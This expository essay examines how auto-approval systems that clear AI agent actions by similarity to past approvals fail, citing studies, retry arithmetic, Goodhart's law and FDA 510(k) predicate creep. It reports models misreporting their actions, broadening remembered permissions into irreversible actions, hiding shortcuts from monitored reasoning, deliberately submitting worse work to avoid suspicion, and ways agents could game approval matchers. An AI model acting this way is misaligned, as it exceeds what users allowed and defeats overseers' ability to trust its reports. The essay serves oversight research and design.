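Yao and colleagues did vary them separately. They had models decide refund, warranty and similar requests by applying written criteria paraphrased from nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. Of 310 draft requests, they kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four trials. For each request, they wrote six near-duplicates, changing a few facts so that the policy called for approving three and denying three.

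In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six trials. DeepSeek then received the request with three near-duplicates that deserved denial, such as one in which the guests had used up the hot water by leaving a tap running for an hour. It denied the refund in all six trials when these cases were labeled DENY and approved it in all six when they were labeled APPROVE.

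Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5 percent of the time without past cases, and at the following rates with them:

| Label on the three past cases | Their facts call for approval | Their facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No label | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1.

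DeepSeek approved most often when the past cases deserved denial but were labeled APPROVE, as happens when a reviewer clicks carelessly. Three correct approvals made it less likely to approve than it was with no past cases. This pattern fits a fortiori reuse. A refund for guests who left the tap running supports one for a guest whose water tank was too small, but a refund for having no hot water at all doesn't show whether a guest who had ten minutes of it should get one. However, the model's instructions were to apply the written criteria, under which the refund to the guests who left the tap running was a mistake.

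Warning the model about such mistakes reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning, 21.8 points with a warning that some past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, and 29.1 points with an instruction not to rely on past decisions. In a test with fictional policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

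The labels mattered most when the past cases closely matched the new request. When the past cases were instead near-duplicates of a different request under the same policy, the label effect was 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A similarity search therefore tends to supply the cases whose labels have the most influence. When keyword search chose the cases from a store of 780, reversing every stored label moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points toward the reversed labels.

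Six other models decided the same requests. In the next table, the label effect is the rise in approvals when labels change from DENY to APPROVE. The facts effect is the change in approvals when unlabeled cases that deserved denial are replaced with ones that deserved approval. Both effects are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that differ detectably from zero.

| Model | Label effect | Facts effect |
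|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1* | −23.8* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2* | −22.1* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0* | −27.2* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0* |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3* | −19.5* |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8* |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2* |

The largest Claude and GPT models tested, Opus and Sol, showed no detectable tendency to follow the labels. The labels may still have influenced them, because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average. With a second set of near-duplicates, which changed only the facts that had made each request a close call, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

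The facts effect is negative for every model in the table, and it was also negative for all six Claude and GPT models on the second set of near-duplicates. When past cases were shown without decisions, these models were less likely to approve the new request after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial.

Yao and colleagues suggest two explanations. In the first, discriminative inference, the model uses the past cases to identify what the new request lacks. After processing cases about guests with no hot water at all, it counts the fact that this guest had some against the claim, whether or not the policy makes it decisive. This is close to what a lawyer does when distinguishing a precedent, and it would be useful if the model kept to differences that matter under the policy. The second, contrast bias, is an error in which strong cases make an average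 one look weak, much as an excellent essay can lower the grade of the next one in the pile.

DeepSeek's approvals fell by about 25 points both for requests that human annotators would approve and for those they would deny. A useful comparison would presumably lower approvals mainly for the second group. This result doesn't rule out discriminative inference, because a model can also respond to an irrelevant difference.

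Past cases made the strongest models agree less often with human annotators. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the annotators' answer 94.9 percent of the time. With retrieved, correctly labeled cases, its agreement fell by 15.4 points, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 19.7 points.

The tasks were different, so these results don't necessarily contradict the Reddit results. The refund models already had the facts and the written criteria, so past cases could do little except distract them. The Reddit communities' past decisions reflected local tastes that their guidelines didn't cover, and Chen and Zhang also had the model consider the cases one at a time. A model checking the sales manager's emails against a clear rule about internal prices is in much the same position as the refund models.

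Yao and colleagues chose the difficult requests for the refund experiment based on DeepSeek's behavior, not that of the other six models. In further trials, 41 of the 65 requests were not close calls even for DeepSeek. The label effect on those 41 was still 41.5 points, so it isn't confined to cases where the model is evenly split. A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote the requests and the past cases, with help from an AI assistant. It is unknown how often a real store of past cases would return three near-duplicates with the same wrong label.

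### When a correct decision leads to a wrong one

A model can also pick up precedents without a store of past cases, because its earlier decisions in a conversation remain part of its input. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals after conversations in which the earlier answers were mostly yes or mostly no. The verdicts shifted toward the earlier answers by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model was unsure. The shift was the same size after five earlier answers as after fifty.

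Those earlier items shared little with the new one beyond their general subject. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, examined what happens when an earlier item is a near-duplicate of the new one. They studied small models that run on a user's own device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. In one task, the small model, called the guard, works through ten old files queued for deletion. The seventh is under an active legal hold, so the guard must not delete it. In half of the runs, the third file is an ordinary one. In the other half, it is a look-alike with the same kind of legal-hold tag as the seventh, but the legal department has lifted its hold, so deleting it is correct. The other tasks involved refunds and unused software packages.

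The effect of the look-alike is the difference between two violation rates:

Δ = P(violation | look-alike earlier) − P(violation | ordinary item earlier).

A guard that judged every item by its own status would have Δ = 0. All 13 models in the study, from nine developers, committed more violations after the look-alike. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was the worst affected, avoiding a violation in 94.5 percent of runs with the ordinary item but only 47.1 percent with the look-alike, a Δ of about 0.47. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 99.5 to 76.6 percent, while Seed-OSS-36B barely changed, from 100 to 99.7 percent.

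The log shows no earlier mistake, because the guard was right to delete the similar file. The first two premises of the argument for reuse hold, but the third fails because the two files, though closely matched, differ in whether the hold is still in force.

Closer similarity made the problem worse. In a timesheet-approval task, the guard had to withhold a 63-hour timesheet that was over the weekly limit and had no exception. Qwen3.5-4B approved it 1 percent of the time with no look-alike in the queue. The rate was 8 percent after the model correctly approved a 48.5-hour timesheet that did have an exception, 34 percent after one for 60.5 hours and 55 percent after one for 66 hours. In other tests, a single look-alike was enough to cause the problem, and three more added little.

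To find out what the guards were carrying over, Tian and colleagues edited the guards' histories. They took runs in which the guard had released the look-alike and changed that one action to skipping the item or asking the user. They left everything else the same, including the notice that the restriction was gone, and had the guard decide again about the restricted item.

This swap doesn't change the restricted item or whether the look-alike was allowed, so a guard that went by status would decide as before. But in all seven models in the main swap test, the guards became more likely to skip the restricted item when the edited action was a skip, and to ask about it when the edited action was a question. To check whether the guards were just repeating themselves, the researchers made the same edit at an ordinary item. That changed the rate of skipping only about a fifth as much, so the guards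 were mostly copying their decision on the item that looked like the new one.

Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87 percent of the effect in every model tested, and usually removed more than restating the rule did. The guard normally has to work out from a record whether a restriction still applies, and copying its earlier action replaces that step. Writing out the status makes the step unnecessary. Measurements inside two of the models support this explanation. Their internal activity still reflected the restriction marking on the seventh item after a look-alike, but it reflected the look-alike's marking in the same way, even though that restriction no longer applied.

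The guards' own accounts would not have alerted a manager to the problem. When the guards had to write a verdict before each action, most of those that violated the rule after a look-alike wrote that the restricted item was allowed. One guard deleted a file that was still on hold, then reported no conflicts because the legal department had released the holds. Only the look-alike's hold had been released.

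Most of these tests used artificial queues and models that didn't reason in writing before acting. The effect also appeared on an existing customer service benchmark in four models with reasoning switched on. Nemotron wrongly lifted 237 of 384 phone line suspensions when it had just correctly lifted a similar one, compared with 18 when it had just made an unrelated change. But none of the seven models tested on a task about sending contracts for signature showed a detectable effect.

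Larger models make a related mistake with permissions they remember. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes for later sessions, and 93 percent of 599 notes recorded broader permission than the user had given. With such notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an irreversible action without a necessary check in 66 to 81 percent of simulated high-stakes tasks, depending on the task type, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35 to 58 percent. Without any memory, both did so less than 1 percent of the time.

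Giving these two models the original conversation instead of a note reduced unsafe actions, but the rate was still 10 to 60 percent. The models extended the permission even though the conversation showed that the user was talking about a small chore. An accepted set can therefore grow beyond the valid set both when the agent writes down what the user allowed and when it acts on the note.

### Separating the cases, or training on pairs

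A simple precaution is to judge each item in a fresh conversation, as Temkit recommends. Tian and colleagues tested a version in which the same model had to confirm each release without seeing its history. This worked in six of seven models. However, it required an extra model call for every release, and the guards asked the user about ordinary items more often. An instruction to check each item's status took less compute but worked in only one of two tests.

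A fresh conversation also removes the precedents, so it can't help a system that is supposed to use them. Such a system could instead use the model to establish the facts and ordinary software to compare cases. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) describes a program in which a language model extracts the factors and a formal procedure applies the past cases. On invented credit card applications, the program did better than the baseline only when the new application had many factors. Language models could handle a few factors without the formal procedure.

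Tian and colleagues recommend retraining the guard with a method they call paired decision distillation. They used Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected models, as the teacher and recorded how it handled queues containing both a released look-alike and a restricted item, in either order. Each queue had a second version in which the restricted record's restriction was lifted, so the correct decision changed while the record stayed almost the same. They then trained eleven of the affected guards to give the teacher's replies at four points in each queue.

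After training, all eleven models avoided violations in at least 99.9 percent of new runs with a look-alike. They released look-alikes at least as often as before, so they had not just learned to refuse. For two of the models, the improvement did not carry over to kinds of task absent from the training data.

The pairs were essential to this result. When the training queues left out the released look-alike, the safe rate of one guard, granite-4.2-8B, fell from 81.8 percent with no training to 42.1 percent. Two other guards still improved, but less than with the full method.

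A company could make similar pairs for its email agent by matching each approved brochure email with a copy that the manager would refuse because it has the price list attached. Like a list of factors, the pairs would cover only the differences someone had thought of.

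## When outputs are produced or chosen because they match

The fourth premise of the argument for reuse is that no process produced or chose the new output because it matches a past approval. This premise failed in the earlier example once the agent used the standard wording for every email, and false clearances became ninety times as common among the emails the matcher cleared.

### Three routes to a false clearance

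Here, a harmful output is one that a careful reviewer would reject. Such an output can match a precedent by coincidence, because training, retrying or some other process favors outputs that pass, or because the agent has a model of what the matcher compares and chose the output to match. The table lists what each route requires.

| Route | Abilities | Goals | How the price list might get out |
|---|---|---|---|
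| Coincidence | Enough skill to write a normal email | None | The agent attaches the wrong file to an email in the standard wording |
| Selection without intent | Outputs that vary, and a process that keeps or repeats those that pass | None concerning the matcher | Emails in other wording stall, so the agent comes to use the standard wording for everything |
| Deliberate choice | A model of the matcher, and the ability to plan with it | An aim that clearance serves and the reviewer would refuse | The agent expects the manager to refuse and avoids asking |

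Selection without intent requires little of the agent because the process around it does most of the selecting. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives two examples. A training loop can keep the copies of a model whose actions earn a reward and drop the others, and a customer can give the next job to the copy that finished the last one. Similarly, a company might try two versions of an email agent and keep the one that interrupts its staff less often. Since outputs that match past approvals are approved automatically, the company would be selecting for matches even though it only wanted fewer interruptions.

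The record of a false clearance would look the same in all three cases, with one output and one precedent. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need to know what happened earlier, such as how many attempts failed, or how the agent behaves when its beliefs about the matcher change.

### How retrying changes the odds

Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a matcher clears 90 percent of safe outputs and 2 percent of harmful ones. Out of a million outputs, it clears 899,100 safe ones and 20 harmful ones, so about 1 cleared output in 45,000 is harmful.

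Now suppose the agent produces up to 50 variants of each harmful output, and each variant has an independent 2 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

About 636 of the 1,000 harmful outputs now get through in some form, and the harmful share of cleared outputs rises to about 1 in 1,400. The matcher still stops 98 percent of the harmful variants it compares, so a test on single outputs would show no change.

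| Variants of each harmful output | Chance that one passes | Harmful share of cleared outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 5 | 10% | 1 in 9,400 |
| 10 | 18% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 50 | 64% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 200 | 98% | 1 in 920 |

With 200 variants, the matcher does slightly worse than approving everything, which would make 1 in 1,000 approved outputs harmful, because it still stops a tenth of the safe outputs but hardly any of the harmful ones. If the agent also retried safe outputs, nearly all of them would pass, and with 50 variants about 1 in 1,600 approved outputs would be harmful.

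These figures depend on the harm surviving every rewrite. If an agent instead starts over after each failed match, and each new email has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, more emails get through but the harmful share stays at 1 in 45,000. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems that generate several answers and submit one that passes a check. On any one task, more tries make it more likely that an answer passes, but they don't change the proportion of accepted answers that are correct.

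In some tasks, however, retrying only gives the same harmful content more chances to be approved. An agent told to send a customer the internal prices will attach them in every version of the email. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that when a check sometimes accepts wrong answers, the best number of tries is often below 10. Beyond that, the harm from wrong answers that pass outweighs the benefit of further tries.

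Variants of one email also resemble each other, so their chances of passing are not independent. Suppose the matcher clears 20 percent of the variants for one in ten harmful outputs, and none for the rest. The average pass rate is still 2 percent, but trying 50 variants of each output gets only a tenth of the harmful outputs through, and the share is about 1 in 9,000. If the variants of each output either all pass or all fail, retrying gets no more harmful outputs through.

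For a given average pass rate, treating the variants as independent gives the worst case. If each variant of a particular output passes with chance q, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. This function is concave in q, so differences in q between outputs can only lower the average result. The drop can be large. In Iyengar's data on math problems, one small model solved an average problem 27 percent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would have solved 96 percent within ten tries, but it solved 61 percent because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. These figures measure correct answers rather than passed checks, but the same arithmetic applies.

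Most auto-approval systems send a failed match to a person, who would probably notice if 50 attempts produced dozens of prompts. The calculation applies better when nobody answers the prompts, as in an overnight run where they expire, or in training, where a failed match may only lower a score. Developers could also limit the number of tries. With a limit of three, the share in the example would be about 1 in 15,000. But to enforce that limit, the software would have to make another similarity judgment, recognizing that differently worded emails are attempts at the same thing.

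### Selection during training

Training can select for matches without any retrying. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this can also spread traits that the grader doesn't score. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. Because the probabilities still add up to 1, the average of ω is 1, and the change in the average level of the trait is

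ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It means a trait spreads if it tends to occur in outputs that become more likely, whether or not it caused their high scores.

For an email agent, s could be 1 when an email contains internal prices and 0 otherwise, and the score could be whether the matcher clears it. In the original example, emails with prices rarely used the standard wording, so the covariance between s and the score is negative. If training kept only the emails that matched, the share with prices would fall from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. Training on a matcher's decisions can therefore make an agent safer, as long as the agent can change what it sends.

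However, if staff and customers decide which files go out, requests for prices keep coming and training can change only the wording. The standard wording then spreads to emails with prices, until the matcher can't distinguish them from emails without prices.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the models ended up ignoring them. A model trained without suggestions answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, so the arithmetic wasn't too hard to learn.

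In the runs where the habit spread, following suggestions often led to a reward, so it was a useful shortcut. But the grader never rewarded agreement itself, and the explanation doesn't depend on the model having any information about the grader. In a separate simulation, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait couldn't spread if none of the possible outputs had it, however closely it was tied to the reward. By the same logic, selection couldn't make an agent send internal files that it can't open.

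The equation explains changes between two points in training but doesn't predict the rest of the run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone starts using it "for control purposes". A matcher uses the pattern that outputs resembling approved ones are rarely harmful to control which outputs are approved.

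Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who permits everything for which M is at least some threshold c. If M is similarity to an approved output and G is how acceptable the new output really is, the regulator is a company using a matcher. They distinguish four ways for the link between M and G to fail:

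- **Regressional:** The proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing high values of M also chooses outputs with a lot of noise. This happens even if nothing responds to the matcher, and it accounts for false clearances by coincidence.
- **Extremal:** Selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. If someone measured the 2 percent error rate on first attempts, it may be wrong for the fiftieth variant of an email.
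- **Causal:** The regulator's own action breaks the link. A developer who gives the agent a template with the approved wording makes every email match, whatever is attached.
- **Adversarial:** Someone else's action breaks the link, either because they have different aims or because the regulator rewards them for a high M. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

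*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem corrects for it. The figure of 1 in 45,000 already accounts for the matcher's ordinary mistakes. The other three kinds change the numbers that go into the theorem. The adversarial kind covers agents that model the matcher, as well as agents that have no such model but can still produce a cobra effect because they are rewarded for clearance.

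Manheim and Garrabrant model an agent that favors outputs serving its own aim when the noise in the proxy is high. Across all outputs, this preference can be uncorrelated with the agent's aim. The correlation appears among the outputs that the regulator permits, because the threshold selects those with high noise. A company that sampled from everything its agent wrote might therefore miss a pattern that was clear among the approved outputs.

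How much damage this does depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how common very large gaps between proxy and goal are (the tail of the gap's distribution). A matcher for outgoing email could produce such gaps. Most bad matches might involve a misspelled name, but a few would disclose the price list.

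### When a penalty moves a behavior out of sight

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which training pressure on a visible signal made the signal less informative. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

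Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

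In a comparable run without that visibility into the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures don't show that the model meant to hide anything, because a penalty on certain words makes outputs without those words more common whatever the model's aims.

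This lesson applies most strongly to approvals when the matcher compares text the agent writes, such as the wording of an email or the agent's description of a command. The agent can change that text without changing the action, just as the Gemini model could drop a remark from its reasoning and still take the shortcut. If the matcher instead compares the recipient and a hash of the attachment, the agent can get a match only by sending an approved file to an approved person, so pressure to match pushes it toward what the manager wants.

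If a developer never trains an agent on whether its outputs were auto-approved, this pressure can come only from retries or from people choosing between agents. In either case, a drop in approval prompts alone doesn't show whether the agent is proposing fewer bad actions or describing them differently.

### Deliberate choice

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set aside deliberate manipulation because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough for it, but said that later systems might well be. Newer models do reason about how software will grade them, and at least one has been shown to act on that reasoning.

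*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether such beliefs affect what a model does. A model that seeks high grades behaves the same as one that tries to do the task properly, as long as the grader rewards proper work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

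With a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Both versions came from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave.

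Højmark and colleagues also cite an incident from Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is closer to how an agent would exploit a matcher, since the model chose its output by predicting how it would look to a checker.

None of these studies documents a model exploiting a store of past approvals. Their graders scored outputs in training or tests, whereas a store clears actions by comparing them with actions approved earlier. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, a released look-alike led guards to release a restricted item, but the researchers had put the look-alike in the queue. To exploit a store deliberately, an agent would need to know that the store exists and roughly what the matcher compares, and to have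 an aim that the reviewer would refuse. The o3 and Mythos results make it plausible that current models could have this knowledge. They are weaker evidence that models would have such an aim, especially models that have had safety training.

A developer could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to approvals by giving two copies of an agent different beliefs about what the matcher compares. If their outputs differed in line with those beliefs, the agent would be taking the matcher into account. An agent that had only learned to use the standard wording would behave the same under both beliefs.

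### Whether ordinary errors matter more

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think that developers should worry about ordinary errors first. A rule like mem7's, which ignores a call's arguments, will approve a harmful call on the first try. Outputs that don't match go to a person, but Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands. That is higher than the 64 percent chance, in the example, of getting a harmful output past the matcher by trying 50 independent variants.

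Ordinary errors also become harder to catch as models improve. Iyengar compared 17 models on a standard set of programming problems, using more thorough tests to identify wrong programs that had passed the basic tests. Only 1.5 percent of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. The likely reason is that better models make subtler mistakes, although training on similar tests may have contributed. If 31 percent of harmful outputs passed the matcher in the example, the harmful share would be about 1 in 2,900 without any retries.

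*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic marking accepted more math solutions than marking by hand, and that the gap persisted however many solutions a model generated. Flawed solutions passed automatic marking more often on harder problems.

The skeptic is probably right about deliberate exploitation, for which the evidence is indirect. But selection can happen without intent, through retries or training that favors what passes, and both are routine. Selection also makes the matcher's ordinary errors worse. If 31 percent of harmful outputs pass on the first try, 84 percent will pass at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.69⁵). A coarse matcher is therefore more vulnerable to selection than a strict one, and fixing its ordinary errors would also reduce that vulnerability.

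A developer who relies on a single measurement of the error rate can be wrong for either reason. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 scoring models let through more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one at the same threshold. The difference disappeared when each model got its own threshold, set so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. A similarity threshold may need the same adjustment whenever a company upgrades its agent, but a fixed rule such as "three approvals and no rejections" has no score to recalibrate. Selection can also change the error rate between upgrades, so the company would have to keep measuring it, for example by auditing a random sample of cleared outputs.

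## When cleared outputs become precedents themselves

The calculations so far assumed that people made every decision in the store. Some systems also store their own clearances and use them to decide later cases. After three human approvals and no rejections, mem7 clears an agent's next call to the same tool. It then records that clearance as another approval, which flux7 describes as "reinforcing the pattern". After 1,000 such clearances, the store would hold 1,003 approvals, only three of them made by people.

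The other 1,000 entries add no evidence, because mem7 clears safe and dangerous calls alike once it has its three approvals. If the three human reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, their approvals lower the odds of danger by about 35 percent, and the automatic clearances that follow don't lower them further. An auditor who mistook all 1,003 entries for independent human approvals would multiply the odds by about 10⁻⁶⁴.

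The rule also prevents the rejections that could correct it. A single rejection would send later calls back for review, but after the third approval mem7 clears the agent's calls to that tool before anyone sees them. Later raising the threshold from 3 to 100 would change nothing, because the stored clearances would already meet it. Case-based reasoning systems also retain solved cases, but normally after testing the solution. A developer could easily fix the count by excluding automatic entries, since each one names mem7 as the approver.

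### How small steps add up

Because mem7 compares only the tool and the agent, storing cleared outputs as precedents can't expand the set of outputs it accepts. A matcher that compares content starts with a much smaller set, which can grow as it stores cleared outputs.

Suppose the sales manager approves an email with the public brochure attached. The second email adds a page of list prices to the brochure. The third attaches only the list prices, the fourth adds the usual discounts, and the fifth adds the lowest price that sales staff may accept. Each email closely resembles the one before, but the last one discloses internal prices to a customer. Similarity is not transitive, so A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C.

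With cosine similarity, a threshold of τ allows an angle of up to θ = arccos τ between two matched embeddings. After n steps in such a chain, the angle between the first and last embeddings can be as large as nθ. At a threshold of 0.95, θ is 18.2 degrees, so five steps in the same direction add up to 91 degrees. The cosine similarity between the first and last outputs is then about zero.

| Threshold | Largest turn per step | Lowest similarity to the original after two steps | Steps until similarity can reach about zero |
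|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.62 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.81 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.96 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.996 | 35 |

These are worst cases, in which every step uses the full allowance and continues in the same direction. If each step used the full allowance but went in a random direction, the average similarity to the original after n steps would be τⁿ. With τ = 0.95, the average is 0.77 after five steps and takes about 45 steps to fall to 0.1. Selection can push a chain toward the worst case, for instance if customers keep asking for a little more detail about prices.

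A chain also needs an actual output at every step. If the brochure email and the one with internal prices are further apart than the threshold allows, and the agent never writes anything in between, the chain can't connect them. An agent that writes more outputs, and more varied ones, leaves fewer of these gaps.

Philosophers call this kind of problem the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but anyone who applies this principle often enough has to call a single grain a heap. On one view, the heap ends at an exact number of grains, although nobody can know that number. On another, "this is a heap" becomes slightly less true with each grain removed, so the principle is almost right for one step but badly wrong over thousands.

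Premise 3 of the argument for reuse, that matching outputs rarely have a relevant difference, has the same weakness. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of introducing a relevant difference, and later steps never removed it, 63 percent of chains of 100 steps would end in a false clearance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anyone can see that a single grain isn't a heap, even when the argument concludes that it is, but a matcher that compares each output only with the previous one never checks whether the final output is acceptable in itself.

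### Comparing with the original

The remedy is to compare new outputs only with cases that a person approved. At a threshold of 0.95, every output cleared by matching a given case is then within 18.2 degrees of it, however many outputs the matcher clears. Any two of those outputs are at most 36.4 degrees apart, a similarity of at least 0.80. The software can still log its own clearances, as long as the matcher doesn't search them for precedents. Each log entry should identify the human approval behind it, so that a company that discovers a mistaken approval can find every output cleared because of it.

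This limits only how far outputs can drift. An email with the price list can still be within 18.2 degrees of the brochure email, as the evidence on near-duplicates showed. It also requires more prompts, because even harmless gradual changes, such as revisions to the brochure every few months, will eventually take an output outside the allowed region. The manager must then approve the new version, which becomes another original.

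People can drift too. A manager who compares each email with the last one they approved might accept all four steps from the brochure to the lowest acceptable price. US regulation of medical devices shows how far approvals can drift even when trained reviewers check every step.

### Clearance by resemblance to an earlier device

Most new medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) reports that the FDA cleared over 3,000 submissions this way in 2022, and fewer than 200 devices by three other routes combined.

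The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also use the same technology, or the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate despite the differences. The manufacturer chooses the predicate and doesn't have to list the other candidates.

A predicate may have entered the market through 510(k), so clearances become precedents for more clearances. Many chains go back to devices sold before May 28, 1976, when the current system began. Even if every comparison in such a chain is correct, the chain shows only that the new device is no worse than one that needed no clinical testing. The US Supreme Court concluded in 1996 that the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety".

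Manufacturers may gain by using their own cleared devices as precedents for new ones. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of 239 startups in which second products tended to clear faster when the firm compared them with its own earlier device. Reviewers may simply have found a familiar device easier to assess.

The chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) traced the ancestry of 77 FDA-cleared meshes. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) found 50 devices, spanning 15 product codes, in the ancestry of a surgical robot. They and earlier researchers use "predicate creep" to mean drift through repeated clearances.

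*Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) describes a chain of only three devices. The FDA cleared a test for illicit drugs in 1995. In 2005 it cleared software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, with the drug test as its predicate, and in 2008 it cleared a test for identifying where a cancer had started, whose predicate was the autoimmune software. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, but that similarity has little to do with whether a cancer test gives the right answer.

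### The ASR hip

In July 2008, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which metal moves against metal. DePuy had not done a clinical study of it. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades.

Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that patients with the device often needed revision, surgery to repair or replace the implant. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the revision rate at about 13 percent within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the device worldwide the same year. The ASR was one of several metal-on-metal designs. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal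 Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 US patients have received metal-on-metal hips.

The ASR XL's ancestry went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because they needed revision much more often than other hips. The ASR XL is therefore a poor example of gradual drift from a sound original, and looking back at the originals would have helped mainly by showing that they had failed. A rule that compares new cases with the first approval is reliable only if that approval was sound.

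RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an article from a society of regulatory professionals, describes a separate problem with the last step of the chain. The clearance relied on the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball. Each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate".

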